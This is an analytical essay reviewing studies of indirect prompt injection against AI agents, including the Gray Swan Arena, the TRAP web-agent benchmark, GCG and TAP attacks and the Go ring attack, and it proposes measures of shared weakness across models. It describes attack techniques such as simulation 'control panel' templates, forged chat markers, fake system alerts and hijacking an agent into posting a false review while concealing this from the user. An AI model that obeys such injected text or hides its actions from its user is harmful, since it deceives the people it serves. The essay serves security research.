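Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI models for security flaws, ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena with several AI developers and two government institutes. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents used tools such as email in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated websites by mouse and keyboard in 8.

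In one scenario, a user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The assistant first read the existing reviews, including one whose text the contestant controlled. The contestant had to make the assistant post a one-star review instead and tell the user that it had posted five stars. Most scenarios also required the attack to keep the harmful action out of the agent's final answer, because a user who knew about it could try to undo the damage.

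Contestants could try a text, look at the agent's response, and submit the text for judging only if it seemed to have worked. The organisers divided the 8,648 successful attempts by all attempts, including those not submitted, which gave a success rate of about 3%. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions instead would have given about 13%.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a low rate produces many successes over thousands of attempts. Contestants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. These counts exclude four scenarios from a pilot round.

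A model's developer mattered more to whether attacks succeeded than its general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, score about the same on a standard set of hard science questions, but contestants' attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Success rates for the three Claude models in the competition were between 0.5% and 1.3%.

### Replaying the attacks on other models

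The organisers picked up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once on each of the 13 models and two others, leaving out the screenshot scenarios for models that can't read images. The table shows the results for attacks from some of the source models.

| Model that the attacks had broken | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
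|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% when rerun | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks that had fooled a robust model usually worked on weaker ones, but rarely the other way around. Sharing a developer made surprisingly little difference. Attacks that had broken Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on Opus no more than 10% of the time, while attacks that had broken Opus worked on every other developer's models at least 44% of the time.

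Two generations of one family can also differ a lot. Of the whole collection of attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% against its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because 344 of the 2,679 attacks had already succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even if all 344 worked again, about 37% of the rest must also have succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

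The organisers suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that some attacks are stronger than others. Suppose a listing fools a shopping assistant whenever the listing's strength exceeds the assistant's resistance. A listing with strength 9 then fools assistants with resistances of 3, 5 and 8, while a listing with strength 4 fools only the first. Any listing that fools the most resistant assistant also fools the other two, whatever models they run on, but many listings that fool the least resistant assistant fail against the others. This would produce the same lopsided pattern even if the robust model had no special kind of weakness.

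### One template for 21 scenarios

Some contestants succeeded in many scenarios with nearly the same text, changing only a sentence or a few words. The organisers found groups of these similar attacks by converting each successful attack into a list of numbers and linking those whose lists were very similar. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In these attacks, contestants told the agent that it was inside a simulation and presented their own instructions as the simulation's control panel.

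One person wrote all 63 attacks, and 63 are too few to cover all 189 combinations of the 21 scenarios and nine models. Still, it is worrying that one person with one idea could hijack agents that do such different jobs and come from several developers.

The group with the second-most scenarios was much narrower, with 11 attacks covering eight scenarios and five models. Another group's attacks worked on nine models but in only three scenarios. Nine people contributed those attacks, so they may have already known the same trick.

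Forged chat markers, the technique from ChatInject, also transferred relatively well. Replayed attacks that used false markers or other fake syntax succeeded about 30% of the time, as did those with invented messages between the user and the assistant. These rates are averages over attacks collected mostly from weak models, so an attacker targeting a robust model would probably succeed less often.

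### Problems with the replay test

Contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. A contestant might have developed a text against Qwen3 VL and then broken Opus with it. The collection could then list the text as an Opus attack, and its later success on Qwen would look like transfer from a robust model to a weak one. The organisers acknowledge that this may have inflated the transfer rates.

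The Opus attacks may also come from unusually easy scenarios. Contestants broke Opus in only about a third of the scenarios, and other models probably fail more often in those too. Separating an attack's strength from the scenario's difficulty would require comparing attacks from different source models within the same scenario.

However, many attacks failed by chance when the organisers reran them on the model they had originally broken. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, and the rate was similar on several weak models. The 44% to 81% success rate on other models is therefore not clearly lower than the rate on Opus itself. The exact percentages are also rather uncertain because they come from 44 attacks, each run once.

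The organisers asked developers to switch off extra filters. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity. All the models date from 2025, and most ran without extended reasoning. The organisers plan new rounds every quarter, partly because such results go out of date quickly.

An earlier competition run by the same company showed much the same pattern. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios in March and April 2025. Over 62,000 of these attempts made the agent break its rules. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, and attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7%. These rates are not comparable with the Arena's, because a session could include several attempts and an attack could succeed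 without the agent concealing anything.

Attacks on the more robust models again transferred best. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports that related models, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, had similar weaknesses. One template, with only the harmful request changed, worked in 58%, 50% and 45% of scenarios on three Gemini models, and in 33% on Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command-R. The Gemini rates are close together, which could mean that the models share a specific weakness or just that all three are fairly easy to fool.

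### The same 630 injections on six web agents

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested every model with the same attacks, which avoided the problem of contestants copying ideas between models. The tests used working copies of six websites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn. Each agent got an ordinary task, such as finding the details of a calendar event, and encountered an injection in text that other site users could have written. The injection combined a persuasion technique from human psychology, such as an appeal to what other people do, with a known way of manipulating language models.

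An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the attacker's button or link. Korgul and colleagues combined 18 tasks with 35 injections, for 630 cases per model. They then checked how many of the attacks that worked on one model also worked on each of the others. On average, 82.5% of the attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on another model, compared with 39.1% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers conclude that an attacker can build attacks against the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones.

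The difference between the two averages is less informative than it looks. GPT-5 fell for 80 of the 630 injections and DeepSeek-R1 for 273, and 71 of these were the same cases. The transfer rates between the two models are

from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1: 71 / 80 = 88.8%

from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5: 71 / 273 = 26.0%

The number of shared cases is the same in both directions and only the denominator changes, so the asymmetry follows entirely from how often the injections succeeded against each model. It can't show that attacks on GPT-5 are of a special kind. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, completed only 22% of ordinary tasks when nobody attacked it, so many injections probably failed because it was a poor agent. Yet the 104 attacks that succeeded against it also transferred well, at about 70% on average, because there were few of them.

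The important measure is how far the number of shared failures exceeds chance. DeepSeek-R1 fell for 43% of all the injections, so if its failures were unrelated to GPT-5's, it should have fallen for about 35 of the 80 injections that worked on GPT-5. It fell for about twice that many. The table shows the same comparison for the other models.

| Target model | Success of all 630 injections | Success of the 80 that worked on GPT-5 |
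|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 88.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 73.8% |

GPT-5's failures overlapped heavily with those of every other model. Of the 80 attacks that succeeded against GPT-5, more also succeeded against Claude than against GPT-OSS-120B, even though Claude was vulnerable to fewer of the 630 attacks overall. This suggests that a shared developer isn't the main cause of the overlap, since OpenAI made both GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

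Much of this overlap may come from the web pages. The researchers used an injection with a button for some tasks and one with a link for others, and 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures involved buttons. Buttons also worked far more often than links in a smaller test that kept the task the same. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, buttons worked 66% of the time and links 9%. Perhaps agents from different developers mainly share a habit of clicking buttons, and the persuasive text around the button matters less. If a shop's agent had the same weakness as a rival's, it would make little difference to the shop whether that weakness was for buttons or for persuasive text.

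The wording did matter in another test, where the researchers raised average success on the calendar site from 3.3% to 18.6% by changing up to 20% of an injection's text to fit the user's task. An attack that works on many models may therefore need some adjustment for each task. The seller would find this easy because she knows customers ask kitchen shops about blenders.

### Strings optimised on a small Qwen model

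The competitions and the web-agent test used readable text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared two automated methods. The first, a version of GCG, produces mostly gibberish, with 15 optimised tokens before a readable command and 15 after it. The second, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), uses a language model to write injections in ordinary language and rewrite the most promising ones based on how the target responds.

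The tests used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, injections tailored to one combination succeeded 23.0% of the time with GCG and 44.6% with TAP, even though TAP never used the model's weights. GCG's gradients were of little use. On two of AgentDojo's four domains, choosing token swaps at random worked about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% with gradients.

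Then they tested whether injections work on tasks they were not built for. They optimised universal injections on 18 combinations from office work, banking and the messaging service Slack, and tried them on new tasks, including travel bookings, a domain left out of the optimisation. On travel tasks, TAP's injections succeeded about 21% of the time, averaged over Qwen3-4B and GPT-5. None of these successes were on GPT-5, so the rate on Qwen must have been about 42%, only slightly below the overall rate on that model of 45.2%. GCG's strings lost more of their effect on unfamiliar tasks.

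So a well-written injection can work on a weak model in quite different jobs, and two firms that build on such a model can't rely on their agents' different tasks to protect them. On GPT-5, the universal injections still worked on new tasks in the familiar domains but failed completely in the new domain, which is more reassuring for firms with a robust model.

To test transfer between models, Hofer and colleagues took GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and ran them on seven other models, using 20 combinations of task and goal.

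| Target model | Injections tailored to one task | Universal injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The success rates on Qwen3-4B are higher than in the first test because the researchers chose injections that had worked. The largest Qwen models have over 50 times as many parameters as the source, but the injections worked on them more than a fifth of the time. On three of the four models from other developers, the injections hardly worked.

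Hofer and colleagues conclude that the strings are largely specific to a model family. This is probably right, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of family from that of robustness. All four outside targets were commercial models from leading American developers, and at least the GPT and Claude models are hard to hijack by any method. The one partial exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was fairly easy to fool in the web-agent test. A stronger test would add a weak open model from another developer, such as one of Google's Gemma models. If the strings failed on that model too, family would be the more likely explanation.

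Some of the success within the Qwen family may also come from the readable command between the strings. On Qwen3-4B, the command alone worked about 25% of the time on Slack tasks and about 20% on banking tasks, but almost never on the other two kinds of task. Testing the larger Qwen models with only the command would show how much the strings added. The readable command might explain why these injections transferred between models of different sizes, unlike the GCG jailbreaks in *One Leak Away*.

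The study used one source model. Optimising the strings on several models at once, as Zou and colleagues did in 2023, might make them work on more models.

Hofer and colleagues didn't replay the TAP injections on other models, but they compared which kinds of attack worked on each model. Crude claims of authority, such as a fake system alert, often worked on Qwen3-4B. GPT-5 mostly ignored them and continued with the user's task. The attacks that worked on GPT-5 looked like material the agent expected to find, such as an invoice with the attacker's bank details. Even the best attacks on GPT-5 succeeded less than 5% of the time, often because the model asked the user a question before acting.

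### The ring attack on Go programs

In the competitions, contestants could carry ideas from one model to another. A case from the board game Go avoids this problem, because the attacker was a program that had practised against only one victim. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained this program to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available. The attacker plays badly and loses to human amateurs, but it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The attacker won over 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play well above the level of the best human players.

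The researchers then had the attacker play two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. These programs and KataGo each have their own weights, but all three learned in a similar way, mainly by playing against themselves. The attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs and should not win any games against such opponents. It was also at a disadvantage because it planned its moves as if it were still playing KataGo.

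People were much better at adapting the attack to different programs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the ring strategy by studying the attacker's games and used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero without help from a computer. Others have since used it against ELF OpenGo and two other programs. The exact moves evidently depended on the victim, but many programs made the same basic mistake, and a person who understood it could adjust the moves.

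Further training can also adapt an attack to a different model. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a strong Go program built on a vision transformer, a different network design from KataGo's. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it. After more training against that program, the attacker won 78%, even though the program examined 128 times as many positions before each move as in the first test.

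Versions of a model from the same training run didn't always share a weakness either. Wang and colleagues tried the attack on versions of KataGo saved earlier in its training. It worked well on one from about a quarter of the way through, but not on a much earlier one.

The Go results show that separately trained systems can share a weakness, and that a low success rate for an unchanged attack can greatly understate how well it would work after a little adaptation. Go systems are only an analogy for shopping assistants, which learn from human text rather than by playing against themselves.

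### Whether a shared base model is the main danger

The success of optimised strings seems to depend on whether the target is related to the source model, while persuasive text often works on unrelated models. This fits the earlier suggestion that readable attacks exploit a shared tendency to follow instructions. However, the comparison combines studies with different models, tasks and definitions of success. A direct test would require building both kinds of attack on one source model and running them on the same related and unrelated targets.

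If the pattern holds, a shared base model matters a great deal for planted backdoors, jailbreaks that a fine-tuned copy inherits, and strings optimised on public weights. Injections in ordinary language are the easiest to write, and a shared model matters less for them because the seller doesn't need to know which model a shop uses if her text works on most of them.

A firm that switches models just to differ from its competitors may therefore gain very little. In the Arena, 53% of the replayed attacks worked on Qwen3 VL and 51% worked on Nova 1 Premier, an Amazon model. A shop that switched between the two to avoid its rivals' supplier would still be about as easy to hijack. Only 2.5% of the attacks, or about 67, worked on Opus 4.5. At least 22 of those were among the 44 Opus attacks, so at most about 45 of the other 2,635 worked on it. For this kind of attack, the new model's robustness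 matters more than whether anyone else uses it.

But if most firms moved to the most robust model, they would all share its remaining weaknesses. The 44 texts that broke Opus might then work against nearly every firm, including those using other models, because attacks that worked on Opus often worked on other models too. Such texts are rare, however, as only about one in 200 of the contestants' roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus succeeded.

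None of these studies compares related and unrelated models that are equally robust, so they can't isolate the effect of a shared family. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B come from one developer but differ greatly in how often injections succeed against them, and so do the two generations of Gemini. A better experiment would match models by overall attack success rate, run the same fixed set of attacks on each model several times, and check whether two Claude models share more failures than a Claude and a GPT model. It would also include promotional text without any command, since all the attacks here were meant to make an agent do something its user hadn't asked for.

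## Measuring how far a group of models shares its weaknesses

Suppose ten shops each run an assistant that falls for 10% of the attacks in a large collection. An attacker picks one attack at random and sends it to all ten. He can expect to fool one assistant, because 10 × 0.1 = 1 whatever the assistants have in common. The chance that he fools all ten is another matter:

failures independent: 0.1¹⁰ = one in ten billion

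failures identical: 0.1 = one in ten

Attacks also succeed against at least one assistant less often when the assistants are identical. All ten identical assistants resist 90% of the attacks, whereas ten independent assistants all resist only about 35% (0.9¹⁰). A market with one shared weakness can therefore seem safe until an attack succeeds against every assistant at once. A shop that tests only its own assistant will find that 10% of attacks succeed, whether the ten assistants are identical or independent. Averaging the results for all ten gives the same figure.

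Average accuracy can improve without reducing joint failures. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail*, Toups, who helped research a study of several models used on the same people, describes data from successive versions of a model. Accuracy rose over the years, but the improvements were for people whom other models already classified correctly.

### Why comparing pairs is not enough

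Pairwise transfer rates give more detail than averages, but they can miss the same danger. The table gives an example with three assistants, X, Y and Z, and four attacks. It shows which assistants each attack fools in two imaginary markets.

| Attack | First market | Second market |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X and Y | X |
| 2 | X and Z | Y |
| 3 | Y and Z | Z |
| 4 | none | X, Y and Z |

In both markets, every assistant falls for two of the four attacks and every pair has exactly one attack in common, so all the transfer rates are 50%. But only the second market has an attack that fools every assistant.

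Real models show a similar pattern. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examines 67 models for firms that want to combine several models' answers. If a firm always passes on an answer from one of its models, its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. According to the technology site TeckNexus, pairwise correlations predicted a β of 2.3% on a set of mathematics problems, but the actual figure was 5.2%. The researchers attribute the difference to a small group of problems that every model gets wrong.

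A small group of attacks that fool every shop has little effect on pairwise correlations. Suppose each of the ten shops falls for 10% of attacks. If 2% of attacks fool all ten and the rest of their failures are independent, the correlation between any two shops is only about 0.18. But the chance that an attack fools all ten is 2%, about 200 million times what it would be if all failures were independent.

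### Systemic adversarial robustness

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, look at the whole group at once by counting how many different attacks it takes to break it. For a group of M models, let C(x) be the set of models that an input x breaks. The attacker may use only certain inputs, such as a harmful request with up to 30 extra tokens. He wants to break a share 1 − δ of the group, so he needs a collection V of inputs that together break at least that many models. Systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is the size of the smallest such collection, divided by M:

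SAR(1 − δ) = (1/M) × min { |V| : the sets C(x) for x in V together contain at least (1 − δ) × M models }

The lowest SAR is 1/M, when one input is enough to reach the target. The highest is 1, which can mean either that every model needs its own attack or that no collection of attacks reaches the target. A high SAR is therefore desirable, but it doesn't show whether the models are diverse or just hard to break.

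As an example, take six shops, numbered 1 to 6, and suppose the blender seller has three listings:

- Listing P fools the assistants at shops 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- Listing Q fools those at shops 1, 2 and 5.
- Listing R fools those at shops 3, 4 and 6.

She needs only listing P to fool half the shops, so SAR at 50% is 1/6, or about 0.17. She needs two listings, Q and R, to fool all six, so SAR at 100% is 2/6, or about 0.33.

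Finding the smallest collection is a well-known puzzle in computer science, the set-cover problem: given many overlapping sets, choose as few as possible that together contain everything. No known method solves large cases quickly and exactly. With language models there is a further difficulty, because nobody can list all the possible inputs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a greedy procedure:

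1. Search for one input that breaks as many of the models as possible.
2. Record which models it breaks and drop them from the search.
3. Repeat with the remaining models until enough of them have fallen.

If the joint search breaks nothing, the procedure attacks a single model, and gives up on that model if this fails too.

The greedy choice isn't always the best one. In the example, the procedure picks P first because it fools the most shops. Shops 5 and 6 are then left over, and they need Q and R, so the procedure uses three listings where two would do. The paper proves a limit on this kind of waste. If k* is the true minimum, k̂ the number that the procedure finds and τ the number of models to break, then

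k* ≤ k̂ ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) × k*

α measures how good the search is. It is 1 if each step finds the input that breaks the most remaining models, and 0.5 if each step is guaranteed to break at least half that many. In the example, τ is 6 and α is 1, so the procedure can't need more than 2.79 × 2 ≈ 5.6 listings. Nobody knows α for language models, so the limit explains how errors arise but doesn't give their size.

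### Digit classifiers with a common teacher

The researchers first tried the measure on three groups of 20 classifiers of handwritten digits. The networks in the first group had the same design and differed only in their random starting point. Those in the second group also differed in training data and methods, and those in the third differed in design as well. A model counted as broken if a slightly altered image changed its answer.

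The most varied group had the highest SAR, and its lead was especially clear when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Variety may not explain all of this lead. Sixteen of the group's 20 models were convolutional networks or variants of them, while the other two groups had none, and convolutional networks might be harder to fool individually.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained a larger network as a teacher, had it label 240,000 new images, and trained the 20 varied models on those labeled images. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell substantially. The success rate of attacks on individual models hardly changed, so testing the models one by one would not have revealed the group's increased vulnerability.

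That is good evidence that SAR can detect something individual tests miss, but weaker evidence about the teacher's effect. The teacher was 99.5% accurate on the original digits, and if it did about as well on the new images, its labels were almost the same as the correct ones. All 20 models also trained on the same 240,000 images, which could have made them more alike even if people had written the labels. Failures similarly overlapped more in Bommasani and colleagues' experiments when models trained on the same records. Repeating the training with the correct labels would show whether the teacher made the models more alike.

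### Language models before and after distillation

For language models, the attack was a jailbreak that added a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. The search started with strings from a model built to generate them and extended them one token at a time. It took candidate tokens from every model not yet jailbroken and kept the strings that worked best on average across those models. A separate classifier labeled each answer as harmful or not.

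The researchers compared two groups of models before and after the models were distilled, first on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and then also on those of Claude Opus 4.6. One group had six models (five Qwen and one Llama), and the other had eight models from five developers. The table gives the average number of attacks per request, calculated from the published SAR values.

| Models to break | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and Opus 4.6 |
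|---|---|---|---|
| All 6 | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| 5 of 6 | 2.31 | 2.18 | 1.25 |
| 3 of 6 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| All 8 | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| 6 of 8 | 3.50 | 2.42 | 2.23 |
| 4 of 8 | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

The numbers fell in every row, but neither teacher was consistently worse. DeepSeek-R1's outputs had little effect on the group of six but a large effect on the group of eight, and the reverse was true of Opus 4.6's.

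Even before distillation (the first column), little more than one attack was enough to break half of the six models, and two were enough to break half of the eight. So the models already had a lot in common, or were at least fairly easy to break.

The researchers tracked a third group, ten small models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, during training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. SAR at 85% fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness, the share of attacks that a model resists, fell by 5.3%. SAR had clearly dropped after a twentieth of one pass through the training data, about three times sooner than individual robustness did. The two percentages are on different scales, so they don't prove that the models became alike faster than they became weak.

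### Is the shared teacher responsible?

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues conclude that distillation from a common teacher makes models' weaknesses more alike. The results fit this conclusion, but they also fit the explanation that fine-tuning made each model easier to break.

SAR falls when models get weaker, even if their weaknesses are unrelated. Suppose any given attack has a 10% chance of breaking each of six models, independently of the others. The chance that it breaks all six is one in a million. If fine-tuning raises the probability for each model to 50%, the chance is 1 in 64, so an attacker who tries 100 attacks will probably find one that breaks the whole group. SAR then drops to its minimum of 1/6, even though the models share no underlying weakness. One could check for this by shuffling each model's results among the attacks, which preserves the attack success rate against that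 model but removes any overlap with the other models beyond chance. The difference between the real SAR and the shuffled one would come from shared weaknesses.

Fine-tuning can damage safety training no matter who wrote the data, and the paper reports no group that received the same amount of fine-tuning without a common teacher. The obvious control would train each of the six models on a different teacher's answers to the same questions. If SAR fell just as much, the common teacher wouldn't be the reason.

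The group of six is also harder to interpret because, according to the paper's appendix, the original models were raw base models with no safety training to teach them to refuse. Some may therefore have counted as resisting an attack only because they rambled instead of answering. Training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs would teach them to answer properly, and the classifier could then mark more of their answers as harmful. The eight models in the other group already had instruction or reasoning training, which makes their decline from 5.41 to 4.07 somewhat more convincing.

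The estimates are also upper limits, since a better search might have found smaller collections. If the search suits the distilled models better than the originals, the estimate falls even though the true minimum stays the same. The researchers found the same trend with several other kinds of attack, which makes this explanation less likely. One of these attacks used readable prompts and needed only the models' answers, but the researchers tested it with 25 requests on the original models and 22 separately chosen requests on the distilled ones.

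Angell and colleagues controlled for some of this in their distillation experiment by taking care to preserve the student's safety training, and jailbreaks still transferred better after distillation. The similarity between student and teacher rose early in training and then levelled off, which resembles the early drop in SAR. Distillation within the Llama family had almost no effect on similarity, perhaps because those models were already about as similar as they could be.

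What Angell and colleagues didn't test is whether two students of one teacher become vulnerable to the same jailbreaks as each other, and this matters more for competing firms. There is a simple reason to expect it. Picture each model's behaviour as a point, with students at s₁ and s₂ and the teacher at t. If each student moves a fraction λ of the way towards the teacher, the distance between the students changes from s₁ − s₂ to

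[(1 − λ)s₁ + λt] − [(1 − λ)s₂ + λt] = (1 − λ)(s₁ − s₂)

If two students each move halfway toward the same teacher, the gap between them halves. But real models don't move in straight lines, and a student may copy the teacher's style without copying its flaws. *Subliminal Learning* shows that a teacher can also pass on traits its outputs never mention, though mostly to students with the same base model. Distillation is probably a source of shared weakness, but nobody has yet separated its effect from that of fine-tuning in general.

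The test conditions also differed from those of competing agents. The attacker had the weights of every model, and the largest model had 32 billion parameters. The models had no system prompts, tools or filters, and the attacks were jailbreaks rather than prompt injections.

Needing fewer attacks may not matter much to an attacker, either. If the blender seller can write a different listing for each shop, writing four texts instead of five saves her almost no work. The number matters more if all the assistants read the same page and it has room for only one text. The useful figure for her would then be the largest number of assistants that one text can fool.

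### Agreement on wrong answers

Measuring SAR takes a lot of computing because it requires attacking every model. Data on ordinary mistakes are much easier to get, since public leaderboards record how hundreds of models answered the same questions. Many warnings about shared weaknesses in AI are based on such data.

The 60% figure that Gradient Institute cites comes from a large study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), and is based on a leaderboard with 71 models. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had picked at random. Sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, as was sharing a base architecture. Both effects are small compared with the roughly 30-point excess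 over chance, so most of the agreement is between models with no obvious connection.

Some pairs of models almost always agreed when both were wrong, for no known reason. For example, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score CVs for the same jobs, then simulated 20 firms, each using a different model's scores and interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the scores were random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview anywhere, but about 20% got none. This applies the joint-failure calculation to real models, although some of those applicants may have been a poor fit, in which case the low scores were correct.

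Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree often just because both are usually right. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), subtracts this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. If both are right 80% of the time on questions with four options, they should agree on the right answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and on the same wrong answer 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 1.3% of the time, or 65.3% in total. If they actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.28. A CAPA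 of 0 would mean that the models agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 would mean that they always give the same answer.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models had higher CAPA. Kim and colleagues found the same trend in their data, so better models seem to make more similar mistakes.

### The objection from hard questions

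Models may fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose two models each get 95% of the easy half of a test right and 45% of the hard half, and their errors within each half are unrelated. Each model fails on 30% of the questions overall, and both fail on about 15%, because (0.05² + 0.55²) / 2 ≈ 0.15. If their errors were unrelated across the whole test, both would fail on 9%. Bommasani and colleagues' measure, H, is therefore about 1.7, even though the models share nothing except the test.

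Goel and colleagues considered this and found agreement only slightly higher on harder questions. But Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the kind of leaderboard data that both earlier studies used, and came to a different view. (Nikhil Garg is an author of the study by Kim and colleagues as well.) They used a standard model from educational testing, in which

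probability that a model answers correctly = Φ(a × ability + d)

Here d is how easy the question is, a is how well the question separates good models from bad ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Letting d vary between questions greatly reduced the excess correlation between language models and in some cases made it slightly negative.

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) reports a similar result for 395 models. Median CAPA was 0.498, while the median correlation remaining after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. These are different measures, so the drop between them is hard to interpret precisely. The working paper is not peer reviewed, the public files are not enough to repeat the full analysis, and only about 4% of possible model pairs had enough questions in common. In a smaller test with ten models and 1,500 new questions, a little dependence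 remained between models from different families.

An adjustment for difficulty can also hide a real problem. Researchers can tell that a question is hard only because many models get it wrong. If all the models in the data share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, and the adjustment will remove the agreement the researchers were looking for. Jo and colleagues show this with OpenAI's models, which seemed almost unrelated when analysed alone. Their excess correlation appeared only when the data included models from other developers. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently complicated notion of difficulty can explain away any pattern of joint failure. They still conclude that some real monoculture exists on the leaderboard of mostly open models, because the models formed clusters that matched their developers and families better than their skills.

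Estimation questions partly separate shared weaknesses from question difficulty, because an estimate can be too high or too low. Difficulty can explain why two models are both far off, but not why both are too high. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 15 small models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that give less weight to extreme cases. Errors were not noticeably more alike within a model family than across families. Common misconceptions in the training data could produce this result, and they would be a shared weakness.

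An attack that fools the assistants of all ten shops does the same harm whether it works because the assistants are alike or because the attack is strong. The reason matters when a shop considers switching to another model. A different model may help if the assistants fail together because they are alike, but if the attack is strong, the shop needs a more robust model, as the results of the injection competitions also suggested.

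### Why shared mistakes are not yet shared exploits

Like H, CAPA describes how models behave on ordinary inputs, while SAR depends on the worst inputs an attacker can find, so two models can make the same mistakes on a test without sharing any exploit.

The kinds of failure also differ. The attacker needs a model to take a particular action, such as recommending his product or sending him a file, so a wrong answer in a chemistry quiz is no use to him. Zinner found that a severe conflict between instructions made joint failure about 4.3 times as likely, and treats this as a separate mechanism from the shared mistakes on ordinary questions. His experiment doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in practice.

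General ability also predicts shared mistakes much better than it predicts vulnerability to exploits. Accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, but contestants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro considerably more often than the similarly capable Kimi K2. A direct test would take, say, 20 models and compare all 190 pairs by the mistakes they share and the attacks that work on both models. Angell and colleagues came fairly close, but they compared the models' representations rather than their mistakes.

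Shared mistakes probably matter most for attacks that look like ordinary text. If all the assistants overrate blenders with dry, technical descriptions, they would make that mistake on honest listings too, and a seller can exploit it without hiding a command. The models' quiz scores are a very poor guide to whether they share a weakness to strings of optimised tokens or forged markers in the chat format.

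## How web content changes what a language model recommends

In the earlier examples, the shopping assistant chose only among listings in its own shop. An assistant that searches the open web has to complete several steps, including finding the blender seller's page, before it can overrate her dry, technical description and let that influence its answer.

### From a question to a recommendation

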